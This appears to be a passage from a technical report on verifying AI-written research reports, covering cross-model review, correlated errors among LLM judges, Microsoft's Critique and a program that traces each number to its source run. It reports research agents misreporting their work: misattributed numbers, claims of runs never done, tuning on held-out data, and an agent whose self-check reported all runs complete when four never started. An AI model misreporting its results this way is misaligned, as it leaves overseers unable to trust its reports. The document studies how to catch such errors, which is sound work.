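The new experiment used three outside reviewers, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the user's original request and three times with the artifact alone. These six conditions and the four same-model conditions from the earlier experiment make ten conditions and 900 sessions. The analysis leaves out 14 outside reviews that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the self-review run with doubtful records.

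### A single outside review

The table compares the four reviewers when they saw only the artifact. A positive result means "error found".

| Reviewer | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

No outside-model condition differed significantly from Claude's fresh-session review, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. Flash, the lightweight model, scored about the same as Claude's self-review (27.1%) when given only the artifact, and lower (24.0%) when also given the request.

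Which model reviewed better depended on the kind of artifact. On code, Claude in a fresh session reached an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, Claude reached 24.5% and GPT-5.4 reached 40.7%, and all six outside conditions scored higher than all four same-model conditions. A research report is closer to a tutorial than to code, so the tutorial result is mildly encouraging for cross-model review of reports. But each group contained only ten artifacts, and Song did not test the difference between them for significance.

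An outside model can also be wrong about something the writer got right. Using keywords, Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature related to the writer's model did not exist. A checker with older training data could reject a true statement about a recent product in the same way, unless it can look the product up.

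### Two reviews instead of one

In the main comparison, one fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

Both figures are the highest in their ranges. Song ran each condition three times, so the runs could be paired in several ways. The mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best mixed pair's share only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

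These percentages count an error as found if either reviewer found it. A writer who received both lists would also get both sets of false alarms. The outside reviews averaged about 3.8 complaints that matched no planted error.

The result changes when the mixed pair is compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The gain was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have no advantage.

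The experiment can't separate independence from capability. Claude's fresh-session runs varied widely, and any pair of them includes a review that found 37 errors or fewer. The GPT-5.4 review in the best mixed pair found 64. Replacing a weak second review with a strong one would raise the total even if both models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 has a different developer and training from Claude, but it also seems to be better at this task.

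GPT-5.4's scores are also in some doubt, because it may have had access to the file of planted errors. It ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the file, but the model could have read it without mentioning it.

Separating the two explanations requires several models that each write and review, so that every reviewer judges both its own errors and the other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) used this design with questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and all six then judged every wrong answer without knowing which model had given it. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, all six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

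The benefit seems to depend on how different the two models are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family. Strong reasoning models gained the most from a verifier from another family. Even among verifiers from other families, those whose own solutions resembled the writer's accepted more of its mistakes. So independence has value of its own, although Song's experiment can't measure it.

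### The chance that both checkers miss an error

Let m₁ be the share of errors that the first checker misses and m₂ the share that the second misses. If the misses are independent, the errors that get past the first checker are no harder for the second than any others. The second checker then misses the same share of them, so

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂

In the best mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors (62.7%) and GPT-5.4 missed 86 (57.3%). If their misses were independent, both models would be expected to miss about 54 of the same errors (35.9%), but they both missed 65.

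Correlation accounts for the difference. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. A checker's average score is then m, and its variance is m(1 − m). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checkers miss, so the average product is P(both miss). The covariance is the amount by which this average exceeds m₁m₂, and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

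P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With ρ = 0, this is the formula for independent misses. Song's counts give a ρ of about 0.31.

| | Both miss | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if misses are independent | 54 (35.9%) | 96 (64.1%) |
| Measured | 65 (43.3%) | 85 (56.7%) |
| Worst case: Claude finds only what GPT-5.4 also finds | 86 (57.3%) | 64 (42.7%) |

As the second model, Claude found 21 errors that GPT-5.4 had missed, fewer than the roughly 32 expected if the two models' misses were independent.

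ρ can be positive even when the models share no false beliefs, because the simple product also assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose half the errors are easy and each checker misses 20% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 80%. Each checker misses 50% overall, so the product predicts that both will miss the same 25% of errors. But if the checkers are independent on each error, both miss 4% of the easy errors and 64% of the hard ones, an average of 34%.

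Song also calculated the independent prediction within each artifact, and the measured totals still fell short. Differences between artifacts therefore don't explain the whole gap, but differences between the five errors in one artifact might. The matching program may also add to it. If an error's location or keywords are recorded poorly, neither reviewer gets credit for finding it, and the error counts as a shared miss.

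An error that both checkers miss reaches the reader, whether they missed it because it is hard to detect or because the models learned the same falsehood. The remedy depends on the cause, however. Replacing one of the models can help with a shared falsehood but may do little for an error that no model can detect without the source record.

### Evidence that errors are shared

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

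In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

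Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while the number expected from their individual failure rates, if failures were independent, was about 127. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 they needed.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes without communicating with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the values. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson said the specification caused neither fault. They warned that their result came from a single application and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory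 predicts, not that it fails.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the admission tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

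A majority vote of three programs still failed less often than a single program, on an average of 131 inputs rather than 387. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Similarly, a second report checker could catch many of the errors the first one misses, even if they miss some of the same ones. But two different models may well misread a results table in the same way if it has a column headed "accuracy" and no note on whether timeouts count as wrong answers.

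Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong.

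Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. More accurate models also had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

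Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second checker most when the checkers are accurate. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula above gives 4.8%. The second judge then catches less than half of the first one's errors instead of more than nine-tenths. These judges were choosing between responses, not checking reports against records, so the exact figures may not carry over.

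A common way to express this loss is the effective number of independent votes. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three judges in this test were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

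*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Using judges from different families reduced the overlap in errors, but much of it remained. The effective number measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

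Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on the questions they got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models disagree, a checker with access to the statute could look up the answer, whereas a vote discards the minority view.

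Choosing the least similar model isn't a reliable approach either, because that model may be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. But the majority vote of a panel that mixed the two groups was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Song found a similar trade-off. When the outside reviewers had the request, Flash's findings overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but Flash also found the fewest errors.

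### Microsoft's Critique

Critique is a feature of Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to a Microsoft support page, a GPT model generates the report and a Claude model then reviews it. Microsoft's technical post of 30 March, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a reviewer that checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the whole request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation. The reviewer then produces an improved version.

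Microsoft itself tested the feature on a public benchmark called *DRACO* (2026). Researchers at Perplexity, which makes a competing research agent, built the benchmark from their users' requests. It contains 100 tasks with an average of 39 criteria each, written with the help of experts in the field. A language model checks whether a report meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met, minus penalties for listed faults.

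Microsoft compared Critique with two baselines, of which its own single-model version of Researcher comes closer to isolating the reviewer's effect. Against that baseline, breadth and depth of analysis improved the most, by 3.33 points, followed by presentation quality at 3.04 and factual accuracy at 2.58. gauravanand also reports a significant improvement in citation quality, mainly from better use of sources Researcher had already found. The overall gain was significant in eight of the ten subject areas.

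The headline figure uses the other baseline, Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best system in the *DRACO* paper. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher. Microsoft calls this a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. It took Perplexity's score from the paper instead of rerunning the system. The two products differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the second model contributed.

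The first comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a second model either, because Microsoft reported no version in which GPT reviewed its own draft. The gain may come from having any second pass. Song's experiment did include same-model pairs. The judge in Microsoft's comparison was GPT-5.2, from the same developer as the model that writes the drafts. *DRACO* found that changing the judge changed the systems' scores but not their ranking. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the same Perplexity system scored 70.5.

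A higher accuracy score also doesn't mean that Critique removed false claims. The average task in *DRACO* has 20.5 criteria for factual accuracy, of which 20.1 reward the report for stating a required fact and 0.4 penalise a specific error. A reviewer can therefore raise the score by adding missing facts, and a false number that no criterion mentions doesn't lower it.

According to Microsoft's support page, Critique "checks and improves a draft report before it's delivered". Neither that page nor the technical post mentions a verdict that could withhold a report, return it to the writer or send it to a person, so Critique as described is not a gate. According to the post, the reviewer strengthens the report without becoming "a second author", but a model that generates the improved report is still writing text, and it can move a number to the wrong row as easily as the first model can. Neither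 document describes another check of the revised text. To make Critique a gate, Microsoft would have to freeze the revised report, compare its claims with the sources and deliver it only if they matched.

The same release includes Council, which has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report. A third model then summarises where the two reports agree and differ. The differences show a reader which claims to look up. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models may have made the same mistake.

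## A claim-to-evidence checker: tracing each number to the run that produced it

An agent that runs experiments for several hours can record thousands of values, and a number in its report may match dozens of them. Checking the number requires working out which recorded value it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to do this without a language model. They tested it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that audited 135 agent-written papers against the agents' own files.

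### Claims and evidence

The program starts from the paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text that becomes the PDF. Agents often store a number under a short name, called a macro, and write the name in the text, so the program first replaces each macro with its value. It then removes the bibliography and collects every number except plain whole numbers. The evaluation covers only claims with at least two significant digits, because a value with one, such as 0.3, matches too many unrelated entries to be informative.

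Each claim has a context, which is the program's only information about what the number describes. In running text, the context is the surrounding 160 characters, or roughly 25 words. In a table, it is the row label, the column header and the caption.

Only machine-written result files, such as data tables, logs and plain-text output, count as evidence. The checker records every number in these files as a separate entry with its context, which is the column header and the first fields of the row in a spreadsheet-style file, or the whole line in a log. The context also includes the file's name and location.

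The program ignores the agent's prose and code as evidence, because an agent can write a number in either without any experiment having produced it. It also excludes copies of the paper, because every claim would match itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues added this exclusion after noticing, while labelling claims, that an early version of the program treated the paper's own rendered text as evidence.

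The program flags a list as raw data if it has more than 20 numbers, a table if it has more than 200 rows, and a log line if it has more than 10 numbers. It doesn't accept raw data as the source of a claim, because a summary figure rarely comes from a data dump.

### From a matching value to a likely source

A recorded value matches a reported number if it rounds to that number under the usual rule. For a percentage, the program also tries the recorded value multiplied by 100, so that 8.04% matches a recorded 0.0804.

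The program then compares contexts. Let C be the set of content words around the claim and E the set attached to a matching entry. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share. The denominator grows with the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, so an entry with a long, generic context can't score well just by containing many words. The score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets. If several entries match the value, the program keeps the highest score, S.

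A wrong number could also reach a high score by luck, when the files hold many similar values under similar names. To test for this, the program creates ten decoys. Each has the same context as the claim, but its value is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units higher or lower in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program scores them like the real claim and calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

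If the real value beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single tie raises it to 2/11, or 0.18.

There are three verdicts:

- certified, if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1
- unattributed, if the value occurs in a usable entry but fails either condition
- untraced, if no usable entry matches the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed these "strict" thresholds before anyone labelled a claim, so they could use every label to test them.

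### Working through some claims

Suppose the table of models A, B and C from the start is in a results file, and the agent writes "Model C reached an accuracy of 84.1%". The claim's words are {model, C, reached, accuracy}. The matching entry, 84.07, has the words {results, model, C, accuracy}. They share three words out of five different ones, so

S = 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67

The decoys run from 83.1 to 85.1 and none matches a value in the table, so p is 0.09. The program certifies the claim.

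Now suppose the agent writes "With the safety filter enabled, model C left 2.31% of the questions blank". The file does contain 2.31, but as model A's median response time in seconds. The claim has eight content words, {safety, filter, enabled, model, C, left, questions, blank}, and the entry has six, {results, model, A, median, response, time}. They share only "model", so

S = 1 / (√13 × √8) = 0.10

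This is below 0.12, and the claim remains unattributed. The matching rule doesn't compare units, so it accepted a number of seconds as a match for a percentage, an error visible only in the wording.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues give a similar pair from real papers. One agent wrote that an entropy rose "to 0.8749 bits". Two entries match, and the better match is a value of 0.87487 named "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the claim. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that compresses its input. That value matches 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the program left the claim unattributed. Human annotators, who did not see the program's verdicts, judged the entropy traceable and the encoder result misattributed.

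With these formulas, the program can also certify a number from the wrong row of a table. Word overlap can distinguish an accuracy from a response time, but it is much worse at distinguishing one row from the next. For example, suppose a report falsely claims that "Model C reached an accuracy of 86.7%". The matching entry belongs to model B and has the words {results, model, B, accuracy}. Two shared words out of six give a score of 0.41, and no decoy matches anything, so the program certifies the false claim. Model C's actual accuracy, 84.07, is never a candidate because it doesn't match 86.7.

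The program has to infer the source from words because the agents didn't record it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents save each claim as a separate record, linked to the field they read and the value they found there. A checker could then look up that field directly. The design hasn't yet been tested with a checker, which would still have to confirm that the field describes model C.

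### Where the unsupported numbers came from

To test the program, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. The annotators saw each passage with the three entries that matched it best and could open other files.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a claim, such as a setting | 45 |

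Excluding the settings and extraction errors leaves 211 claims, of which 53 were unsupported. In 47 of those 53 (89%), the value existed in the files but belonged elsewhere.

The researchers deliberately included extra certified claims in the sample, so it doesn't reflect the papers as a whole. They corrected for this by weighting each claim by N/n, where N is the number of eligible claims in its group and n is the number they labelled. If a paper had 90 uncertified claims and they labelled nine, each of the nine counts ten times. After weighting, the wrong-source share is about 81%.

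The same kinds of mix-up recurred. Besides the baseline score credited to the proposed method and the timing reported as a multiplier, the examples include:

- a wrong statistic: the paper gave an error of 0.045, but that value was the standard deviation of a different run
- a wrong aggregation: the paper gave an average over three seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers), but the value came from a single seed
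- a wrong condition: the paper gave an error of 0.144 for one version of a model, but the files recorded it for another

Even the six missing numbers aren't necessarily made up. The agent quoted some from earlier literature and seems to have calculated others while writing, without saving the calculations.

The 81% is weaker evidence against invention than it looks, because an invented number can also match one in the files by coincidence. In a separate test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported values by seven units in the last decimal place to make them wrong, and about 87% still matched a number in the files. Annotators would probably have put many invented numbers under "wrong source" too. The patterns are more persuasive than the percentage. For example, a single seed's result reported in place of an average is hard to explain as chance, although a match with a number from a timer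 could well be a coincidence.

*Into the Unknown* describes the failures differently. The benchmark's judge, a language model, failed 114 papers on the integrity check. It found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of them, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claims of work never done in 68. A paper can have all three faults, and one contradicted number is enough for a paper to be counted.

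The two accounts are compatible. If an agent reports model B's accuracy for model C, the number is misattributed and also contradicts C's record. But many false claims about the work contain no decimal number, and the program skips whole numbers, so the 81% doesn't cover them. In one paper the agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and in another it claimed ten seeds when it had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude from the judge's verdicts that agents mostly describe their work inaccurately and seldom cheat openly, though either can mislead a reader. Criteria on tracing numbers failed 38% of the time, and those on hard-coded results failed 1%.

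Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 540 questions to be answered from US company filings. It scored separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, quantity, period, unit and scope. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares in a games company, but only one firm in the group held that number. The whole group held 2,854,645.

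In 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims, the number matched its source but had the wrong meaning. These include cases where correct arithmetic produced a wrong answer; without them, the range is 54% to 72%. The agents also had to quote the lines they used, which gave them less opportunity to make things up than they would have in a freely written paper.

### Why presence is a poor test

A test that checked only for presence accepted 95% of the unsupported claims in the development papers and 87% of those in the papers set aside for a final test.

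Part of the reason is volume. Suppose the files contain n values, spread evenly over N possible printed numbers. The chance that an arbitrary number matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^n

With three-digit numbers, N is about 1,000, so an invented number has an 86% chance of matching at least one of 2,000 recorded values. A fourth digit lowers that chance to 18%. Extra digits therefore help catch invented numbers, but not misattributed ones, because those values are in the files.

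### What each part of the checker adds

The table shows how the program performed on all 211 labelled claims as Alfaqeeh and colleagues added parts to it. A positive result means the program certified the claim. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong values that each version accepted.

| Rule | Certified | Of these, traceable | Precision | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
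| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 87.4% |
| Ignoring bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 71.7% |
| Adding the context score | 103 | 95 | 92% | 18.9% |
| Adding the decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 1.3% |

The context score removes the most misattributed numbers, cutting accepted unsupported claims from 48 to 8. The decoy test then removes 18 certifications, 17 of which were correct, but it also greatly reduces the acceptance of numbers constructed to be wrong. Whether the test is worth keeping depends on how often agents invent results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep it because they don't want a certifier to approve values that don't exist.

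The full program was right in 78 of 85 certifications (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%). On the papers set aside for the final test, it was right in 27 of 29. On those papers it certified about a third of the traceable claims (weighted), and its coverage was 23%.

In one group of 37 traceable claims that the checker missed, 13 scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many of its words were about the others. In 6 cases, the results formed a dense grid and the decoys matched as well as the right entry. In the remaining 18, a different entry, often a log line, scored higher than the right one.

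Looser thresholds raised certification recall to between 51% and 55% on the final test, but lowered precision by six or seven points. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried replacing word overlap with an embedding, which represents phrases with similar meanings as similar numerical values. At the same target precision, this version certified 21 claims, compared with 57 for the original. Names in result files often differ by one short term, such as "std" or "mean", and general-purpose embeddings seem poor at distinguishing such terms.

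### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, passage and three best-matching entries that the annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims, about twice as many as the program did in the same sample. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with 7 for the program, and all 19 were misattributed numbers.

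Despite this difference, the precision of the two methods was similar, because the model also accepted many more good claims. Precision depends on how many claims are sound to begin with. If π is the supported share, r the certification recall and a the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

About 75% of the sampled claims were supported. The model's precision was 89% and the program's was 92%. If only half the claims in a report were supported and the other rates stayed the same, the model's precision would fall to 73% and the program's to 79%. Both methods would therefore be least reliable on reports with the smallest share of supported claims.

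The program and the model work better together. On the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the program made 57 certifications, 51 of them correct. The model confirmed 52, including all 51 correct ones. Requiring both checks to pass removed five of the six errors without losing a correct one, for a precision of 98%, with an interval from 90% to 100%. However, the model depended on the program for its evidence, since the program had selected the three entries.

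A model's verdict can also change from one run to the next. *Into the Unknown* had two models each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 87% of the papers the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 58%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program gives the same verdict every time and shows the entry behind it, so a person can see why it certified a claim.

A deterministic program isn't necessarily independent, though. In one case from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program that checked whether all the runs were complete, using a list of runs taken from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. An independent check would have compared the results with the original plan.

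### What to do with uncertified claims

An uncertified claim can still be true. In the papers set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified claims were traceable, as were 61 of 95 in the development papers. After weighting, those shares were 57% and 72%. A gate that treated every uncertified number as an error would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

In a report with 200 eligible claims, the program would certify 46 at 23% coverage, and about four of those would be wrong. The other 154 would go to a person, who would find that between 88 and 111 are traceable and the remaining 43 to 66 are unsupported. At three minutes per claim, the review would take almost eight hours.

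The language model can help the reviewer decide which claims to check first. The program left 72 of the 129 claims uncertified. The model rejected 22 of these, and 19 of those were unsupported. It accepted the other 50, and 40 of those were traceable. If these proportions held for the 154 claims, the reviewer could start with about 47 rejected claims and find around 41 unsupported ones. About 21 more would be among the 107 claims the model had accepted, so a reviewer who stopped after the rejected claims would miss them.

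The number of claims left to review also depends on which agent wrote the paper. The program certified an average of 76% of the claims in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the seven other agents. A 200-claim report would leave about 49 claims to review at Astra's rate and about 184 at Claude Fable 5's. The Astra figure comes from only four papers, with 113 claims in total.

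A checker's faults can look like the writer's errors. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault, such as misread dates, while testing their scoring program. Fixing these raised the share of Claude's numbers that passed the check on meaning from 71% to 94%, with no change to Claude's answers. An expert review suggested that, even after the fixes, the program was wrong in about 20% of the cases where it failed a number on meaning.

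### An agent with high marks and few certified numbers

The benchmark's judge found that the eight Claude Opus 5.5 papers the program could check met 93% of the integrity criteria on average, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. But the program certified only 14% of the numbers in those eight papers.

The judge may have checked too little of each paper. It applies about 2.4 criteria per paper to tracing numbers, while these eight papers contain around 150 eligible claims each. If an agent reported its main results correctly but was careless with the rest, a judge that looks mainly at the main results would still give it a high mark.

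The program may also miss good claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but sat in sentences full of other numbers. Others were values the agent had calculated while writing, which appear in no file. The program doesn't do arithmetic, so it can't confirm a difference between two recorded accuracies unless the agent also saved the difference. A writer that reports many differences and ratios would have a low certified share even if every calculation were right.

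The available checks don't settle the matter. About 99% of Opus 5.5's values occur somewhere in its files, but so do most wrong values. The program certified 50% of traceable claims for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for all the other agents combined, but this comparison doesn't isolate Opus 5.5. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat the judge's narrow view as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require a labelled sample of Opus 5.5's numbers.

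### Limits of the evidence

These rates come from one benchmark, with nine agents and fifteen research problems. The program relies on LaTeX papers and machine-readable results, so reports in other formats would need a different version. It also failed to finish on 33 of the 135 submissions, mainly because their files were too large. Agents may report very large experiments differently.

Two members of the research team labelled the claims. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims that both labelled, giving a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89. One annotator had by then revised four labels after a consistency check with an AI assistant. Before those revisions, κ was 0.75, although the other annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards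 "wrong source". The development labels may therefore have been too generous, in which case the program's precision on them is somewhat overstated.

A certified number can still be wrong, because certification only shows where the number came from. In 23 of the 135 papers, the benchmark's judge found that the agent had used held-out data during development. Held-out data are test examples set aside to measure performance on unfamiliar cases. If an agent tunes its method on them, the final score will probably be too high. The program can still certify that score because it is in the results file under the right name.

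## SAGE and data-to-paper: restricting a report to recorded numbers

A program that checks a finished paper has to infer where each number came from. The one built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced about half of the sound numbers they labelled. Three systems instead limit the numbers a writer may state and enforce that limit. SAGE gives the writer a list of permitted numbers and blanks any table cell that doesn't match the records. Data-to-paper makes the writer link each number to the output it came from. In VeriGraph, software fills the numbers into the writer's sentences.

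### SAGE's list and register

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, an agent that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. The paper is mostly about recovering from failed experiments, but SAGE also restricts what the papers it writes may report, in two stages.

Before the writer starts, the system derives a list of permitted table entries from the summary of the best experiment. The list contains the metrics, the numbers for each condition (a method or setting that the experiment tested) and the permitted comparisons between pairs of conditions. The writer's prompt includes this list and an instruction to leave out standard deviations that the experiment did not measure.

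After the writer finishes, a program compares every number in the tables with a register of measured values. It accepts a number within 1% of a registered value and replaces any other number with three dashes. It also rejects drafts that contain no measured results or that name made-up conditions.

The list pairs each number with its condition, but the table check doesn't seem to enforce the pairing. According to Ma and colleagues, the register holds measured values, condition names and metric names, as well as rounded values, percentages and permitted arithmetic combinations. The program matches each cell against these values and separately looks for unknown condition names. Ma and colleagues don't describe a test of whether a value belongs in the row and column where it appears.

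Suppose the draft table gives model B's accuracy, 86.7%, as model C's. The cell passes because the register contains 86.73 and "model C" is a known condition. The list gave the writer the right figure for C, but the writer has to follow it to avoid the error. The check is a presence test, the kind that accepted most unsupported claims in the experiment by Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

### How easily an invented number passes

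The 1% tolerance can also let invented numbers through. Suppose the register holds 200 values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the writer invents a result of 0.80. The program accepts it if any registered value lies between 0.792 and 0.808, a range that covers 1.6% of the scale. The chance that at least one value does is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^200 = 0.96

So the invented number has a 96% chance of passing. The accepted range is narrower for smaller numbers, so an invented 0.10 has a 33% chance.

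Extra decimals don't help, because the range around 0.8013 is just as wide. The usual rounding rule would require a record within 0.00005 of 0.8013, which would lower the chance to 2%.

Another remedy is to store each value with keys, such as its run, metric and condition, and to compare a cell only with values that have the same keys. Suppose the 200 values come from five runs that each measured four metrics under ten conditions.

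| Keys that must match | Values left to compare | Chance that an invented 0.80 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 96% |
| Metric | 50 | 55% |
| Metric and condition | 5 | 8% |
| Metric, condition and run | 1 | 1.6% |

A real register could be smaller than this, since SAGE builds its register from a single experiment summary, or larger, since one of SAGE's experiments grew to 216 conditions.

Keys matter even more for misattributed numbers. Without keys, a real value in the wrong cell always passes, while with all three it passes only if it is within 1% of the right value. But competing methods often score that close together. If one method scores 90.5% and another 90.1%, a table that swaps the two results passes even with all three keys, although it shows the wrong method as the winner. The rounding rule would catch the swap.

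### What remained in SAGE's papers

Ma and colleagues ran SAGE on 12 research topics and obtained 11 papers. They did not measure what either reporting stage prevents. Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, covers only the recovery from failed experiments. They also ran the table check on their main baseline's papers, so comparing SAGE with that baseline doesn't isolate the check's effect either.

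The closest evidence on whether the check makes papers more faithful is a comparison with AI-Scientist-v2, another research agent, whose papers did not go through the check. A language model judged how well each paper's code and results supported its analysis. SAGE averaged 34.6 out of 100 and AI-Scientist-v2 averaged 39.2, a difference within the judge's noise. The two systems differ in many other ways, and SAGE's average includes a zero for the topic on which it wrote no paper. Still, these scores provide no evidence that the check made the papers more faithful as a whole.

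Blanking also damaged the papers. In a blind review of eight of them, a language model found blank or degraded result tables in all eight and gave an average score of 2.25 out of 10. One of the main defects was text that stated numbers the program had blanked in the tables. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0002 in its text, while the matching table cell contained only dashes. The program had blanked the unverified number in the table as intended, but it didn't check the text.

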